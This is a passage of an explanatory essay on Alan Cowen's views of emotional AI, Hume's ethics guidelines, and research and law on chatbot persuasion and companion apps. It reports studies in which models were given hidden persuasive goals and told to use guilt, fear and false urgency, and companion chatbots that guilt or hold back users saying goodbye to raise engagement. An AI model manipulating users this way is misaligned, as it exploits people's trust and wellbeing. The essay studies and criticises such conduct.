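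No public example has turned up of Hume removing a customer for breaking the guidelines, or of an app publishing the anonymized results. Hume may handle such cases privately, and it can close an account at any time without giving a reason, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has ever lost access for breaking the rules. The company also advertises the guidelines less than it used to. What appears to be an older version of its about page ended the list of values by stating that the Initiative's guidelines guide "all of our work", but the current page doesn't mention the Initiative.

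### Reading well-being from expressions

Several of these safeguards rely on emotional expressions, and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett thinks companies read too much into them. In 2019 she and four other scientists reviewed more than 1,000 papers and concluded that nobody can accurately infer emotions from facial movements alone. She told AOL that most companies she knew of were still promising to do it. She added that a study can find an average pattern that doesn't fit any individual in it.

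Though not replying to Barrett directly, Cowen says Hume aims to understand only people's overt expressions. Hume AI warns developers never to assume a one-to-one match between expression and experience. Its labels describe what people often say an expression means, and developers shouldn't treat them as readings of how someone feels.

That is a good defence of the product, but it leaves a problem for the safeguard, because a developer who treats laughter as a sign of well-being is inferring how people feel, whatever the label. The inference is most reliable in a large A/B test. If the software misreads people equally often in both versions, many of the errors cancel out and the comparison can still be useful. The errors don't cancel out when an assistant adapts to one person, as Cowen wanted in 2023, and in that case Barrett's point about averages is hard to answer.

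Even an A/B test fails if one version changes how people express themselves without changing how they feel. A cheerful voice may make people respond with more polite cheerfulness, like the barber's smiling customer. Errors also don't cancel out when they all lean in the same direction. AOL cites research in which some emotional AI systems disproportionately attributed negative emotions to Black people's faces. When AOL's reporter said "I love you" to Hume's model as spitefully as possible, the model scored it 1 out of 1 for love. Cowen said the model had probably never heard anyone say those words in that tone.

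The Initiative advises developers to pair expressions with self-reports, which would catch some of these mistakes. Doing so loses some of the convenience that makes expressions attractive, because people have to stop and answer questions.

### Who writes and applies the rules

Cowen told TWiT that an independent committee wrote the guidelines, but the Hume Initiative lists him among its eleven members. Another member is the Berkeley psychologist Dacher Keltner, whom an older Hume AI page lists as the company's chief scientific advisor. The other nine include a privacy lawyer, a specialist in health law and a former research director at Affectiva, another emotion-AI company. AOL noted that Cowen is on the board. It quoted him as saying that Hume allows only supported uses and that the Initiative welcomes feedback, but he does not discuss his own role in either remark.

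The committee includes a company's founder, but its ban on optimizing for engagement is stricter than many companies would accept. The bigger weakness is that Hume also decides whether its customers comply, and in 2022 it was the Initiative's only funder. Neither organization has named an outside body that could find Hume itself in breach of the rules.

Hume also profits if developers measure emotions. The Initiative places expressive behaviour in its top tier and recommends it because developers can record it more often and less obtrusively than self-reports. Hume sells this kind of measurement, and its current tool can score speech for 415 kinds of expression and 190 qualities of voice. The conflict of interest is limited, because a developer can meet every monitoring standard with questionnaires, without paying Hume.

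Cowen argues that companies have a commercial incentive to behave well. In 2022 he told the podcast Giant Robots Smashing Into Other Giant Robots that a company can be more successful if it makes ethical commitments, because customers who can see a public and possibly legal promise have less reason to be suspicious. He thought this was especially true for a company that "wasn't going to do anything unethical anyway", since the promise would barely restrict it.

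A company's promise is harder to keep when keeping it would lose the company money. If a large customer wants a voice model that keeps people talking, Hume has to turn the business away or relax the rule. The 2024 blog post predicted pressure from investors and asked how Hume could keep growing while checking every user. By the time of the interview in *Hume AI's Enterprise Playbook*, more than 200 people a week were signing up for Hume's platform.

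## How his view compares with research and law on persuasion and companion chatbots

Cowen's examples of manipulation usually begin with an AI system detecting how someone feels. But some of the strongest evidence that chatbots can influence people comes from experiments in which the chatbot could not see or hear the person and mostly presented facts.

### Persuasion without reading emotion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, exchanged messages with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and then rated the statement again. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

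The researchers also assigned each model a strategy. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and models told to provide facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Two strategies that were more psychological did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences. Each extra checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Personalization added only 0.43 points on average, even though some versions used the person's age, politics and reasons for their opinion.

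So a chatbot can change people's political views without knowing much about them. But the researchers personalized with opinions and demographics, not emotional cues in people's voices, so the experiments don't show how much reading emotion would add. Changing someone's mind about housing policy is also a different task from keeping a lonely person online.

The training results fit Cowen's account better. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the person's opinion. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted shift. In open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, though nobody had asked for less accuracy. In a separate test, telling a model to make things up did not make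 it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a side effect of making more claims. Cowen describes this kind of accident, but his account concerns feelings rather than facts.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared newer models with skilled people. The models beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers coached the debaters and made the AI write at human speed and length, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. People also felt less understood by the slower AI, but that rating fell only about half as much as their rating of its arguments.

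Facts may not fully explain why AI is persuasive. In a final experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised nearly 15 pence more per person, and people rated it as more empathetic than the fundraisers.

Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is somewhat reassuring about a single political conversation, but less so about a companion chatbot, which can talk to the same person again the next day.

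### How DeepMind defines and tests for manipulation

Google DeepMind, Cowen's new employer, had a policy on manipulation before he arrived. In September 2025 it added manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which sets out how the company looks for severe risks in its most capable models and responds to them (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the April 2026 version, a model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe additional harm could reasonably result (Google DeepMind, 2026). The company would then need to judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model. It calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

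The framework focuses on what a model can do rather than on what its training rewards, which is Cowen's concern. Google also classes manipulation as misuse, in which someone uses the model to cause harm. A companion chatbot that slightly isolates millions of people because its maker rewarded long conversations doesn't fit this category well, since nobody is misusing it. Google has other policies for less severe risks, so their omission from the framework doesn't mean that the company ignores them.

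*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepMind's researchers test for manipulation. The paper defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, whereas rational persuasion gives people evidence that they can examine and reject. On this definition, manipulation always does some harm, even when the outcome is good. Cowen would have to disagree, because he distinguishes manipulation from personalization only by the end goal. By DeepMind's standard, the assistant that waited for the widower's lonely evening manipulated him, even if he is happy in his new home.

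The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the finance studies, participants divided imaginary savings between a safe fund and a risky one, discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, and divided the savings again. They were then led to believe they could stake a real bonus on their choice. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as getting participants to favour the risky fund. In one condition they also instructed it to use manipulative tactics, including guilt, fear and false urgency. A control group read cards that favoured one of the funds.

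In the public policy studies, the model used at least one such tactic in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% when not. However, the extra manipulation often made no significant difference to what people believed or did. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less influence, while disparaging other groups was correlated with more change in belief. These correlations are exploratory, and the model may have used guilt mainly when someone was already resisting. The model was most effective on finance and least effective on health.

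One would expect an emotionally manipulative AI to use feelings such as guilt and fear, so this is mild evidence against the idea that emotional pressure is especially powerful. But Akbulut and colleagues tested only text, and they list audio, companionship and vulnerable people, the cases Cowen worries about most, as subjects for later work. An average across thousands of paid volunteers could also hide harm to a vulnerable few.

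DeepMind's approach has an important practical advantage over Cowen's because a tester can measure what a model does to people without knowing what its developer rewarded. But DeepMind still decides what to do with the results. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the April update, criticizes it for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Hume's enforcement of its own guidelines has the same weakness.

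### Attachment to companion chatbots

Companion chatbots are a better test of Cowen's account than political arguments, because their makers often profit when people keep talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with a character, then the researchers sent a farewell and recorded the reply.

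| App | Replies to a goodbye that the researchers judged manipulative |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies claimed that the character would suffer, or described it physically holding the user back. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish would lower it to 31%.

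Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose in its charter. Its score is what Cowen would predict, but it is only one app, and the researchers didn't know what any of the companies had trained their models to do. Money doesn't explain the whole pattern, since Replika's characters were more than twice as likely to manipulate as Chai's, even though Chai carries advertising and Replika doesn't. Some characters may plead because many stories in their training data include people pleading.

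To find out whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds after a polite farewell, 98 seconds when the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing, and 42 seconds when it said it existed solely for them and needed them. Curiosity and anger explained the extra engagement, but enjoyment and guilt did not.

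This is good evidence for Cowen's objection to engagement as an objective, because a system that measures success by messages would count an angry user telling the chatbot to back off as a success. It also shows that a chatbot can apply emotional pressure without reading emotion, since it only has to recognize a goodbye. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it. Needy and coercive replies drew the worst reactions, so a company that optimized for engagement over a year might drop those but would have less reason to drop the teasing ones.

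Spending a few extra minutes with a chatbot does not by itself show unhealthy attachment. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI describe a four-week trial with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They detected no significant effect of these assignments on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

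An engaging voice, which is what Hume sells, did no measurable harm or good compared with text over those four weeks. But all the groups used a chatbot, so comparing them can't show whether chatbots make people lonelier. In its account of the research, OpenAI reports that people who used the chatbot for longer each day had worse outcomes, as did people who saw it as a friend or became attached easily. The company says these correlations don't establish cause.

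Cowen would address users' attachment to AI by training it on their long-term well-being. On 29 October 2025, the day he recorded his interview with TWiT, Character.AI announced a blunter measure. It would stop people under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November, though they could still use other features, such as making videos. Parents had sued the company over harm to their children, including a 14-year-old's suicide.

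When Leo Laporte raised the ban with him, Cowen defended Niantic's character Dot as a kind of entertainment. He told TWiT that it had guardrails and couldn't be confused with "another human that has its own set of needs". This standard is sensible, but it concerns what a character claims about itself, so it restricts design as well as setting a goal for training. Even a small green creature like Dot could say that it will be lonely when a child leaves, so someone has to make sure that it doesn't.

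Cowen also defended AI advice. He said that much of what people ask psychologists is fairly basic, such as how to reply to a friend or how to meet people, and that some find it comforting not to be judged. He wasn't sure that a great chatbot for this existed yet. Character.AI's age limit doesn't take this help away from shy teenagers, as a ban on all chatbots would, because they can still ask a general assistant. For children, the limit seems a better choice for now than training on long-term well-being, because a company can apply it immediately, while the training needs data that Cowen admits is hard to get. However, an age limit doesn't help lonely adults.

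For adults, Bakir and McStay (2024) take a middle position in *Is Deception in Emulated Empathy Innately Bad?* They distinguish weak empathy, which is detecting and responding to people's states, from strong empathy, which also involves fellow feeling and responsibility for the other person. They call it deception when a chatbot sounds as if it cares, because it displays strong empathy but has only the weak kind. They argue that this deception can be acceptable if it serves the user, but not if it violates trust, loyalty or fiduciary responsibility, such as a lawyer's duty to put a client's interests first.

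Cowen's ideal AI, which has no objective that competes with the user's well-being, resembles a lawyer loyal to her client, but a client can sue a lawyer who betrays her. Bakir and McStay want continuing tests and ethical oversight to separate AI that serves people from AI that exploits them, while Cowen's proposal relies mostly on the developer to get the objective right.

### What the law restricts

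Cowen thinks the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, restricts the wrong thing. He told TWiT that a company may let its AI respond to people's faces and voices, but that labelling what people express would be "against the law, or at least heavily restricted". He argued that a company could therefore build an AI that maximizes engagement and "uses your emotions in a manipulative way", while anyone who wanted to study this would need those labels. He thought the law was well meant but could do no good.

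The Act does more about manipulation than this suggests. Article 5 bans AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also bans AI that exploits vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Both bans cover systems that either aim to distort behaviour or have that effect, and neither requires anyone to have labelled an emotion. They have applied since 2 February 2025, almost nine months before Cowen's interview.

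But much of what worries Cowen could remain legal. As Akbulut and colleagues note, the bans apply only where a practice causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Eighty extra seconds with a chatbot would not meet that threshold, though a year of isolation might if a regulator could show that the chatbot caused it. The Act also doesn't name loneliness or low mood as a vulnerability, so a lonely adult in comfortable circumstances may have to rely on the more general ban.

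His description of the rules on labelling is too broad. The Act bans AI that infers emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it generally permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk and requires measures such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Those who use such a system must also tell people when it is analysing them. These rules don't cover a chatbot that guesses someone's mood from typed words, because text isn't biometric data.

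Cowen has found a weakness in the definition, though. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer emotions or intentions. A voice model that responds directly to the sound of someone's voice, without producing a label such as "sad", might fall outside the definition even if it has learned to exploit sadness. A company that advertises its model as understanding emotion would find it harder to argue that the definition doesn't apply.

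The claim about research is weaker. The Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It also generally exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, except tests in real-world conditions. A university could label the expressions of volunteers talking to a chatbot. Researchers can also study manipulation without such labels, as De Freitas and colleagues did by timing how long people stayed and asking how they felt.

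A developer that follows the Hume Initiative's advice and tracks its users' expressions after release would probably be running a high-risk system, even if it did this only to protect them. The developer could use questionnaires instead. Hume sells expression measurement, so Cowen also had a commercial reason to dislike the rule.

Most of that burden does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems, including emotion recognition, and 2 August 2028 for others. The amendment has therefore delayed the protection those duties were meant to provide, along with the obstacle Cowen complained about.

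California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, whether or not they read emotion. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is AI. The operator must also have a published procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. For these users, it must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.

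People injured by a violation of California's law can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation, a remedy that the Hume Initiative's guidelines don't provide. But the law regulates what a chatbot discloses and how it handles a crisis, not its training objective. An earlier version of the bill was closer to Cowen's position because it would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging more engagement. Legislators removed that clause before passing the bill, so operators may still train companion chatbots to keep children talking, although they must remind them to take breaks.
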